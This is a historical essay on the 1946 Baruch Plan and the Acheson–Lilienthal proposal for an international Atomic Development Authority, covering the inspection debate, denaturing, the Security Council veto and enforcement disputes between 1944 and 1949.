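# The Baruch Plan and the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

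## How did control of atomic energy come before the United Nations?

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan, a United States proposal for the international control of atomic energy, to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international body called the Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed all atomic work dangerous to security, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union replied five days later with a draft treaty that put the destruction of the bombs first, and the two governments never resolved this difference. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The negotiators suspended their talks that November, according to the chronology in Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972).

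Scholars still study the episode because influential people in the only country that had a decisive weapon seriously considered giving it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines it for lessons about newer technologies, including artificial intelligence.

### How a bomb is made

Most of the work in making an atomic bomb goes into getting the explosive material. This material must be fissile, meaning that it can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's core) splits an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further atoms. Writers in the 1940s usually said "fissionable". The material comes from uranium ore, but only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer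 in charge of the American bomb programme, explained the two ways round this to Henry Stimson in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

One way to make material for a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and the heavier uranium-238 are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes, which the lighter atoms cross a little more easily. Another sent electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a sharper curve and land in a separate receiver.

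The other way is to make a new element in a reactor. At Hanford in Washington State, engineers stacked graphite into a huge block, ran tubes through it and loaded them with ordinary uranium. Some of the neutrons from splitting atoms kept the chain reaction going. Others lodged in uranium-238 and turned it into plutonium, which is also fissile. After about three months, workers took the uranium out and extracted the plutonium, this time by chemistry, since plutonium and uranium are different elements. A reactor can also turn thorium, another metal, into a third fissile material, uranium-233.

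The bomb then has to bring enough fissile material together fast enough to explode. One design fired a piece of uranium-235 down a gun barrel into another piece; the other used high explosives to crush a sphere of plutonium. This was difficult, but it was a smaller job than producing the material. In April 1945 Groves counted about 47,000 operators and 32,000 construction workers at Oak Ridge, and about 6,100 people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and built the weapon. Anyone who hoped to control the bomb would have to deal with the mines and plants that supplied the material.

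A country that wants only electricity needs many of the same things as one that wants a bomb. It mines and refines the same ore, it may enrich the uranium in the same kind of plant, and its reactors inevitably produce plutonium. The two programmes diverge late, when somebody decides how to use the material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by David Lilienthal's board of consultants, called the peaceful and military work "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Baruch built his plan on this American study of March 1946. The report argued that if governments merely promised not to make bombs, each would have to rely on its rivals' word, even though the bomb gave an advantage to whoever attacked by surprise.

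### Bohr, Bush and Conant

The first calls for international control came before the atomic bomb had been built. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project when he reached England. He raised his concerns with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. In a memorandum of 3 July 1944, he warned Roosevelt that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He later published parts of the memorandum in an open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). Bohr wanted the allies to consult one another while they were still allies. He thought a shared danger might make them cooperate where ordinary diplomacy would not, and that the confidence this created could carry over into other disputes.

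Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Bohr's memorandum gave no specifics on inspection, raw materials or what would happen to existing weapons. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he wrote that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date with the science. But Roosevelt and Churchill had already rejected his approach in September 1944, in a secret note signed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the project, records that the idea of telling the world about the bomb, with a view to an agreement on its control, was "not accepted". The two leaders also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

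Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, suspected after meeting him that something like it existed, and complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had thought the matter "only part way through". According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Bush feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts and eventually lead to a catastrophic conflict. On 30 September he and James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, sent Stimson an alternative. Under their plan, countries would share scientific information freely and keep back only manufacturing and military details. An international organisation would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, factories and military facilities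 in every country, including the United States.

Neither Bush nor Stimson passed this on to Roosevelt. That October, Bush wrote to Conant about the long-term control of biological warfare, which the two men could discuss more openly than the atomic bomb. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Biological Warfare* (2012), they meant to use this issue to test reactions to the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

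### From Stimson's offer to the Agreed Declaration

Roosevelt died in April 1945 without leaving his successor, Harry Truman, a settled policy. That spring, a committee of senior officials under Stimson recommended that the United States stay ahead in atomic weapons while seeking political agreements with Moscow, which left open the hard choice between the two. At the Potsdam conference in July, Stimson advised Truman that no control body could work if it had to rely on a police state, but seven weeks later he had changed his mind.

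Stimson had given up hope of using the bomb to change the Soviet system, though his opinion of that system had not improved. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he argued that if the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion and the Soviet effort to build a bomb would both grow. He proposed a direct American approach to Moscow, after discussion with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same, and would impound its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use the weapon without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last, because Stimson thought Moscow would not take seriously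 a scheme that came out of loose debate among many small countries.

Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he thought the other risk was greater. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote. However, according to a memorandum from the same month in the State Department's published papers, he did not recommend telling the Russians how to build the weapon.

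Truman instead chose to work through the United Nations. Much of the design came from Bush, who gave the secretary of state, James Byrnes, a plan in stages on 5 November 1945. In the first stage, a UN agency would spread scientific information and open basic research to scientists of all countries. In the second, the UN would develop an inspection system while countries gradually exchanged information on raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. Zaidi and Dafoe identify this as the first proposal to set out such a sequence.

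Byrnes asked what would become of American bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that the country might go on producing fissile material but store it as plain bars, for later use in power plants, and invite international inspectors to examine it once a workable inspection system existed. The material would then be unavailable for a sudden attack, although with some preparation the bars meant for power plants could still be made into bombs.

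Ten days after Bush's plan, Truman announced the Agreed Declaration with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. In the text kept by the Truman Library (1945), the three leaders conceded that no nation could have a monopoly of the weapon and that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. They promised to share basic science with any country that would reciprocate. Because industrial uses of atomic energy relied on much the same processes as bomb-making, they would share practical industrial knowledge only once "effective enforceable safeguards" existed. They asked for a UN commission to work out proposals in separate stages, each to be completed before the next began. Stimson had been ready to extend trust first, but under the Declaration the Soviet Union would have to accept safeguards before it received anything of much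 industrial or military value.

Byrnes took the idea to the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow, held from 16 to 26 December. He had earlier hoped that the atomic monopoly would make the Soviets more manageable, but turned to cooperation after finding that it did not help him in negotiations. The State Department had loosened Bush's scheme so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. The Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda and then, to Byrnes's surprise, accepted the proposal for a commission, changing only which body it would answer to.

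### The commission and the veto

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). This was the Assembly's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), and it passed by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting. The Soviet delegate welcomed it as "the first important act of the joint efforts of the United Nations", in remarks printed alongside the *Resolution on Atomic Energy*. The Assembly took the commission's four tasks from the Agreed Declaration. It was to make specific proposals:

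- for the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for control of atomic energy to the extent necessary to ensure that it served only peaceful purposes;
- for the elimination from national armaments of atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction;
- for effective safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

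Nobody settled whether the weapons had to be eliminated before or after the safeguards were working. The American and Soviet governments could therefore both vote for the list in January 1946 and disagree by June about which step came first.

The commission's members were the countries on the Security Council, plus Canada whenever it had no seat there, which made twelve in 1946. The Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for peace and security, and only it can order sanctions or the use of force. It then had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A substantive decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Any permanent member could therefore veto a decision that the other ten members supported, including a decision to act against itself.

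The Americans had wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly, where decisions went by majority and most members were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. At the Moscow conference, the Soviets insisted that it report to the Security Council and be accountable to it "in matters affecting security". The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the Soviet Union could then use its veto to halt any action by the commission that it disliked. Byrnes agreed to the change, so the United States had accepted a veto over the commission's work six months before Baruch tried to restrict it.

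### How long would the monopoly last?

How much the United States should offer, and how soon, depended partly on how long it would remain the only country with the bomb, and American estimates varied widely. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in September 1944 Bush and Conant gave the Anglo-American lead three or four years at most. Groves told Stimson's committee in the spring of 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years. Stimson, in his September memorandum, allowed for anything from four to twenty years and thought the exact figure mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would by then be a willing partner. Lilienthal's consultants warned in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the American advantage would disappear, and that the United States might even be the more exposed side once atomic weapons were widespread.

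The disagreement was partly about ore. Groves believed that the only substantial known deposits lay in the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau, and the United States and Britain were already buying up the Congo's output. This probably encouraged him to think the lead would be long, though he does not draw the link in his memorandum to Stimson. The memorandum also reports that Soviet agents had been seeking information on the project since early 1943. Bush and Conant doubted that anyone could monopolize the raw materials. Lilienthal's consultants put more weight on knowledge and industry. They observed that the basic science was known all over the world, and that a bomb required the same industry that countries were building anyway to raise their standard of living.

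Those who expected a short monopoly wanted to bargain early. A 1946 paper in the State Department's files stated that "this preeminence will wane with the passage of time" and called for the United States to take the lead on control before other nations had weapons of their own. Groves, who expected the monopoly to last twenty years, saw a lasting military and diplomatic advantage and had much less reason to hurry.

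The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and a few weeks after the first American test in July 1945. Bush and Conant had estimated this interval very closely before either country had a bomb, but the Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

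## How would international ownership of dangerous atomic work have functioned?

Five consultants, only one of them a physicist, designed the Atomic Development Authority in less than eight weeks. In January 1946 Byrnes had asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to lead a committee on atomic safeguards. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee soon concluded that the American delegate to the UNAEC would need a plan to propose, and it recruited the consultants as a board under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The physicist,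 J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war. The formal title of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report is *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls Oppenheimer the plan's lead technical adviser and primary author. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Summerscales, traces the plan's focus on uranium to Oppenheimer's belief that control could not rest on secrecy. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, however much physics they knew. Oppenheimer also wanted people of many nationalities to work together on atomic energy, and he wrote in 1948 that control had always seemed possible only on that basis (quoted in a congressional history on govinfo).

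The consultants had expected only to list the options and their weaknesses, but after a month they agreed on a plan. They offered it as "a place to begin" and left the Authority's charter for other governments to help write.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

The common proposal at the time was a treaty that would ban atomic weapons, leave each country in charge of its own atomic industry and send inspectors to check for cheating. The consultants first tried to make this work but unanimously concluded that it could not, for reasons that had more to do with how governments and inspectors would behave than with physics.

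Suppose two rival countries each run a reactor and have promised to use the plutonium only for power. Both reactors are legal, but either government could secretly decide to use its plutonium in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues argued that the resulting suspicion would push governments into secret work, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a strong reason to cheat first. They thought the rivalry over uranium would be far more powerful than the existing rivalry over oil.

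The inspectors would also have had an enormous job. Material could go missing at any stage between the mine and the bomb, and the consultants found no single stage where checks would be reliable enough on their own. They quoted an estimate that one enrichment plant of the membrane type used at Oak Ridge would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would check the accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also expected officials to bribe or threaten inspectors, or be accused of it, and every incident to become a diplomatic quarrel.

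Inspectors might also fail to recognise a factory if its operators had discovered a better process that the inspectors had never heard of. An agency that only policed would do no research, so it would steadily fall behind the people it was meant to watch. Good scientists would not want to join it either. The consultants compared its likely recruits to the men who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

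The consultants did not explain how they reached the figure of 300, and their view of who would apply for the job rests on little more than common sense. Their argument about purpose is much stronger because it does not depend on the number or ability of the inspectors. If a plant is legal for one purpose and illegal for another, finding it does not reveal what its owner intends. The consultants still regarded inspection as vital, but they wanted to change what was legal so that inspectors would have an easier question to answer.

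### Dividing dangerous work from safe work

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that countries give up the right to do certain kinds of atomic work and that an international Atomic Development Authority do that work instead. It opposed giving the Authority a complete monopoly because that would be hard to live under, would disrupt much of American industry, and would cut the Authority's staff off from outside experts.

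*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defines work as dangerous, whatever the owner's intentions, if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb or could do so after small alterations to the plant. These problems are getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon.

| Work | Who would do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Every known route to a bomb needs uranium |
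| Enriching uranium | The Authority | The plant can make bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority | The plant can make bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It bears directly on weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Countries and private bodies | It cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors | Countries, under licence | They hold and make too little material |
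| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries, under licence and closer supervision | Turning the fuel into bombs would take years |

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as the science changed, and wanted the Authority to review it constantly. They also admitted that the safe work depended on the dangerous work. Fuel for a licensed power reactor would have to come from one of the Authority's production reactors, which would split roughly one atom for every atom of plutonium they made and give off heat in the process. The Authority would therefore generate about one kilowatt for each kilowatt generated under national control. If atomic power had grown into a large industry, the Authority would have owned about half of it.

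### The trouble with denaturing

Leaving part of the industry in national hands depended heavily on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, in the hope of spoiling it for bombs while leaving it usable in a reactor. Chemical methods cannot separate the two, so a government that wanted the fissile part back would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought that a country diverting the fuel of one licensed power reactor might take two or three years to make a few bombs.

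Secrecy rules kept the consultants from publishing the technical details, and some readers gave denaturing more importance than the consultants had. Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the plan. Groves called together twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to clear up the confusion. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, twelve days after it published the plan. The scientists wrote that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself and that the consultants had never claimed it could. Building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such plants would need only some months, so nobody should count on even a year's delay without good assurance that no such plants existed. With some materials, denaturing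 would only make a bomb much weaker, not prevent it.

In his June speech to the UNAEC, which Wu reprints, Baruch said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. The following spring, even Oppenheimer admitted to one of the commission's committees that neither he nor, to his knowledge, any of his American colleagues knew how useful it would be. His testimony was published as *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (Oppenheimer, 1947).

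Denaturing is possible for uranium but not for plutonium, so Zaidi and Dafoe are too sweeping when they write that it is not technically possible. Mixing uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 makes it useless for a practical bomb, and international inspectors today treat uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as unsuitable for direct use in one. The obvious candidate for denaturing plutonium is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. But fast neutrons can split plutonium-240 too, so adding it does not make the mixture harmless. In 1977 the American government disclosed that it had exploded a bomb in 1962 using plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade.

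The consultants' power reactors were safe only if they contained no extra uranium that neutrons could turn into plutonium. But denatured uranium fuel contains uranium-238, which neutrons do turn into plutonium, so a licensed reactor burning it would have made some. Small research reactors would still have been safe because the quantities were so small. Large power reactors would probably have needed much closer inspection or would have had to be reserved for the Authority. Countries would then have kept less of the industry than the consultants had promised them.

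### The Authority at work

The Authority would have owned all dangerous atomic work, making it a very large industrial company with some of the powers of a government. Its first task would have been to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control by surveying countries' territory and owning or leasing their ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also gives it the mines and refineries, and has it sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels. The Authority would also have taken over Oak Ridge and Hanford and built similar plants elsewhere. Its reactors could have supplied heat to the host country as steam or electricity, and the host government would have decided who received it.

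A country that wanted a research reactor would have sent its design to the Authority, which would have suggested improvements, issued a licence and leased the country denatured fuel. The Authority would still have owned the fuel, and the lease would have given its staff a right to visit. The consultants wanted these visitors to be working scientists and engineers, who would understand what they were looking at, and wanted them to come partly to help, so that their hosts would have some reason to welcome them. Power reactors would have needed more frequent visits and a careful review of the design. For example, the Authority might have required permanent iron or lead parts, so that nobody could replace them with uranium to make plutonium.

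The consultants raised the possibility that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned for access. They did not say what would happen if the government refused.

Although the Authority's purpose was to prevent atomic bombs, it would have had the only laboratories in the world for studying them. The consultants wanted this for the same reason they objected to ignorant inspectors. If somebody found a way to explode denatured fuel, the line between safe and dangerous work would be in the wrong place, and the Authority had to learn this before any government did. Oppenheimer told the UN committee that one or two laboratories would probably be enough to test fundamentals, such as whether a certain denatured material could explode. He thought work on fuses or small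 gains in efficiency made sense only for someone preparing for war.

Oppenheimer also wanted to narrow the ban on national research, forbidding work on explosives only where it required significant quantities of fissile material. He argued that nobody could enforce a ban on thinking about bombs, but a competent agency would know where the material was and what was happening to it. His proposal departed from the American working paper of the time.

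Events soon showed that the agency would have needed to keep up with the science. In 1946 the consultants said that the reactions between light elements that power the sun could not be reproduced on earth in the foreseeable future. By 1947 Oppenheimer was telling the UN that no law of nature forbade it and that the agency should examine any sound scheme. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses such reactions, in 1952, less than seven years after the consultants' forecast. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission explosion to set them off.

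The peaceful benefits of atomic energy were supposed to attract good staff to the Authority and make it more than a police force, but the prospects were modest. Oppenheimer guessed in 1947 that atomic power would need thirty to fifty years to add substantially to the world's power supply. Scientists might still have joined the Authority for the research, but governments short of electricity had little reason to hurry into the arrangement.

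### Why a national enrichment plant would have raised the alarm

If only the Authority could own enrichment plants, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for, as they would under a ban with inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, describes this as the reasoning behind Baruch's version too. A nationally owned uranium mine or plutonium reactor would also have been a violation. The consultants also wanted warning signs simple enough for the public to understand, since a government might need public support to respond.

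This rule settles what an illegal plant means once it is found, but does not help anyone find it. The consultants were inconsistent about how hard detection would be. In one chapter they conceded that a country might be able to hide even a vast effort to make bombs. In another they wrote that an effort large enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide". They had a reasonable argument for the more optimistic view. A secret programme would need ore, a refinery, a large plant, a lot of electricity and many specialists, and the Authority would need to find only one of these to know that something was wrong.

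The consultants knew that the argument would weaken if the plants became smaller, and remarked that the great size of the plants at Oak Ridge was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, later allowed much smaller enrichment plants that use far less power.

### Strategic balance and the seizure of a plant

The Authority would have had no army, so a government could have occupied the plants on its own territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted this, suggesting that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". It relied instead on spreading the plants and stocks among countries, in what it called a strategic balance. In 1946 the United States had Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and other countries had to either trust its intentions or start secret programmes of their own. If the Authority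 ran similar plants in several countries, a government that seized the plants on its soil would know that others could do the same.

Baruch estimated in his speech that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only twelve months, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret.

If the Authority ran plutonium reactors in countries A, B and C, and A's soldiers expelled its staff in January, the other governments would hear of it almost at once. A would still have to operate the reactors, extract the plutonium and assemble a weapon, so on Baruch's estimate it would have its first bomb the following January. If B and C seized the plants on their own territory in February, they would have bombs about a month after A. Baruch doubted that any nation would start a war with only one bomb, and the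 consultants thought that making enough bombs to influence a war would take a year or more after the seizure. A would therefore have broken the agreement for a one-month lead that it could hardly use. The consultants hoped that governments would reason this way before attempting a seizure.

Now suppose that A has spent two years secretly making the non-fissile parts of a bomb and preparing to extract the plutonium. Baruch gave no figure for this case, but assume that it cuts the time to four months. A has its first bomb in May, while B and C, if they have prepared nothing, have theirs the following February. The lead is now nine months, and A may have several bombs before anyone else has one. B and C can protect themselves by making similar preparations, but then all three countries have secret weapons programmes, and the rivalry that the Authority was meant to end has returned. D is badly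 placed in either case because it has no plant to seize and must depend on B or C to defend it.

Distributing the plants among countries to keep a balance has another drawback. Without the Authority, A might have been several years away from a bomb. With one of the Authority's plants on its territory, it is about a year away. Every country that received a plant for the sake of balance would also have gained a head start. The consultants could reply that the proper comparison is with a world of national atomic programmes, in which A would own such a plant anyway and its neighbours might get no warning. This reply is convincing for a country already close to building its own plants, as the Soviet Union was, but much less so for a country that would otherwise have built none.

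The consultants hoped to delay bomb-making after a seizure by keeping stocks small and, as far as practicable, denatured. But an enrichment plant can remove the denaturant from uranium. A government that seized both the stock and the plant would need much less time than the one to three years the scientists had allowed for building and using a separation plant.

### The bombs that already existed

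All this machinery was meant to prevent new bombs, and the consultants wrote very little about the ones the United States already had. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons. The consultants listed the American stockpile among the things that would have to end or pass to the Authority, on a timetable that governments would negotiate. They did not say whether the Authority would keep the bombs, take them apart or watch the Americans take them apart. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began work. The American government would decide that later, in light of its own security.

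Barnard and colleagues defended leaving the timetable open by arguing that it would affect whether governments accepted the system, but not whether the system worked once it was in place. This is true of the finished system, in which nobody has any bombs, but not of the years before that, when countries would be very unequal even if the plants were perfectly balanced. In the example above, if B still had a stock of finished bombs, seizing a plant would be extremely dangerous for A, while B could seize its own plant and be in no danger from the others for months.

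Baruch's speech in June was only a little more definite. Once a system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, and its existing ones would "be disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty", but nobody had written the treaty yet.

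## What did Baruch change, and did the veto matter?

Truman named Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC on 18 March 1946, ten days before the State Department published the consultants' plan. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance and advised presidents of both parties. Some people thought him unqualified, but Truman needed someone Congress trusted. The Senate would have to approve any treaty, and many in Congress were reluctant to share atomic information with other countries. Wu writes that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once the committee had a written assurance that there would be "no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards". The assurance also ruled out any agreement without the consent of Congress. It therefore limited what the American delegation could offer the Soviet Union from the start.

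Truman had chosen Baruch for his reputation, so Baruch could have done damage by resigning. This probably helps explain why he got so much of what he wanted. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because he thought it made him a "messenger boy" for other people's policy. He was satisfied that his own views would count only after he talked to Truman and Byrnes, and he and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power he had been promised.

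Baruch also brought his own advisers, including two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him. Hancock did not want the consultants, complaining that scientists carried the "inelasticity" of their own field into international politics. The two groups met several times that spring, but the plan's designers no longer controlled it.

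Baruch had hoped to propose abolishing all weapons, not just atomic ones. Byrnes told him this would be "a serious mistake", and a senator advised him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch may have insisted on punishments partly to make up for losing the larger scheme. Truman approved the punishments before Baruch's speech of 14 June. Six days after the speech, Truman endorsed "all the provisions" of Baruch's proposal at a press conference (Truman Library, 1946), but added that there would of course be negotiation.

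### What was new in the speech

Most of the consultants' design survived. The Authority would still run the dangerous plants, spread them around the world, license safe work and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Baruch left the timetable for giving up bombs and secrets almost as open as the consultants had. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch's speech |
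|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases the ore and runs the mines | The Authority has "dominion" over supplies, in a form that varies with local geology and economics |
| Plants making fissile material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce |
| Existing industry | The Authority avoids a complete monopoly | The Authority interferes as little as possible with private, corporate and state arrangements |
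| Violations | No list of offences | Five offences |
| Punishment | Not discussed | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto to protect a violator |

Baruch never defined "dominion", but the word left room for companies to go on owning mines. This had a practical advantage, because uranium often comes out of the ground with other metals, and an Authority that owned every mine would have had to run other metal businesses too. But company ownership weakened the plan's means of detecting violations, which was to treat any mine outside the Authority's hands as one. If companies could own mines under supervision, inspectors would have to check how much ore left each mine and where it went, the kind of policing the consultants had wanted to avoid. Acheson still held the stricter view that autumn. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ross recorded him as saying that international operation was essential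 at all three steps (mining, production and use) and that covering only one or two was worthless.

The five offences, in the text of the speech that Atomic Archive reprints, were:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
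- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

These offences varied widely in seriousness, since a government could commit the fourth by obstructing an inspector and the first by destroying a city. Baruch wanted "condign", or deserved, punishments for all of them but did not specify any. He said only that the penalties should be as serious as the nations wished, and as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested punishing individuals on the principles of Nuremberg, where the wartime allies were then trying German leaders. But the allies could hold those trials only because they had already defeated Germany.

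The Department of Energy treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out of their plan. Conant had warned them at the start that sanctions belonged to the Security Council, and one of them thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment. In private they expected a serious violation to end in war. Wu recounts that one member of the group imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and seize a plant. He would need about a year to make a bomb, and in that time the other members would go to war with him using conventional weapons, starting with air raids on the plant.

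When the two groups met, the consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed writing sanctions into the plan. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch thought the American people should know how little warning they would get, which he put at three months to a year. It is unclear where he got the lower figure.

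### The case against the veto

The veto let a permanent member of the Security Council block action against itself, so Baruch told the UNAEC that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". One of his reasons was that action had to be quick: "The bomb does not wait upon debate. To delay may be to die."

The need for speed was a weak argument against the veto. The Security Council could vote on the day it met, and even a government that seized a plant after secret preparation would hardly have a bomb sooner than that. A much better reason for Baruch's clause was that if the Soviet Union or one of its allies broke the treaty, the Soviet delegate could block punishment indefinitely. The treaty's penalties would then apply only to countries that had neither a veto nor an ally with one. The Soviet Union's frequent vetoes in the Council's first months made this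 argument more persuasive in Washington.

The American government had itself wanted the veto when the Charter was drafted. Its experts had looked for a way to let the Council override a permanent member, but the administration would not let anybody order American forces into war without American consent, and assumed Congress would not either. Baruch now proposed to give up some of that protection in atomic matters.

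Giving up the veto over punishments was a much smaller sacrifice for the United States than for the Soviet Union. On 30 December 1946 the UNAEC adopted its first report, which recommended that no country have such a veto. Kihss (1946), in the collection *1946*, reported that the vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Canada, one of the ten, had no seat on the Security Council, but if the other nine had voted the same way there, the Americans would have had two more votes than the seven they needed. The Soviet Union could expect to lose nearly every such vote, and *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* describes its veto as "a great comfort and reassurance" against a usually hostile majority.

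### Would a vote have stopped a great power?

Acheson thought Baruch had led the country into an insoluble problem. On 2 November 1946 he spent three hours explaining why to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly. He said there was no sheriff who could enforce the law against a state. The violator everybody in the United States had in mind was the Soviet Union, not a small country. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, he said, the world would divide almost at once into a Soviet bloc and an American one, roughly equal in power, and there would be war. The forces that the UN Charter provided for would be no good against a major power. Ross recorded Acheson's view that it was all "really paper talk" apart from the question of whether governments would act.

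The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann made much the same objection in public. He argued that governments would decide for themselves whether to fight, and that neither a Soviet veto nor a majority vote could change their decision. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, the council of the League of Nations formally found it in breach of the Versailles treaty, but nobody used force. In June 1950, Truman ordered American aircraft and ships to help South Korea some hours before the Security Council voted to recommend such help.

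But the objection gives too little weight to the months between a violation and a bomb. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a government that throws inspectors out of a reactor on its own soil has not attacked anybody. Other countries would therefore have had the weakest legal grounds for stopping it when they had the best chance of doing so. The American delegation noticed this and, in a memorandum of July 1946, suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. Such a definition could have given governments much of the freedom to act that Baruch wanted without changing the veto. Acheson thought it would matter little, but by November Baruch's own staff were looking to Article 51 as a way out of the dispute.

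The best argument for automatic penalties is that they might prevent violations. Admiral William Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, made this argument in a letter to Baruch, who had asked for his advice. Leahy believed that only fear of punishment would make people want to comply, and that even the most aggressive nations would hesitate if they faced "practically certain retaliation in kind". He wanted the treaty to outlaw the use of atomic bombs unless a majority of the Security Council authorised it in response to an unlawful atomic attack.

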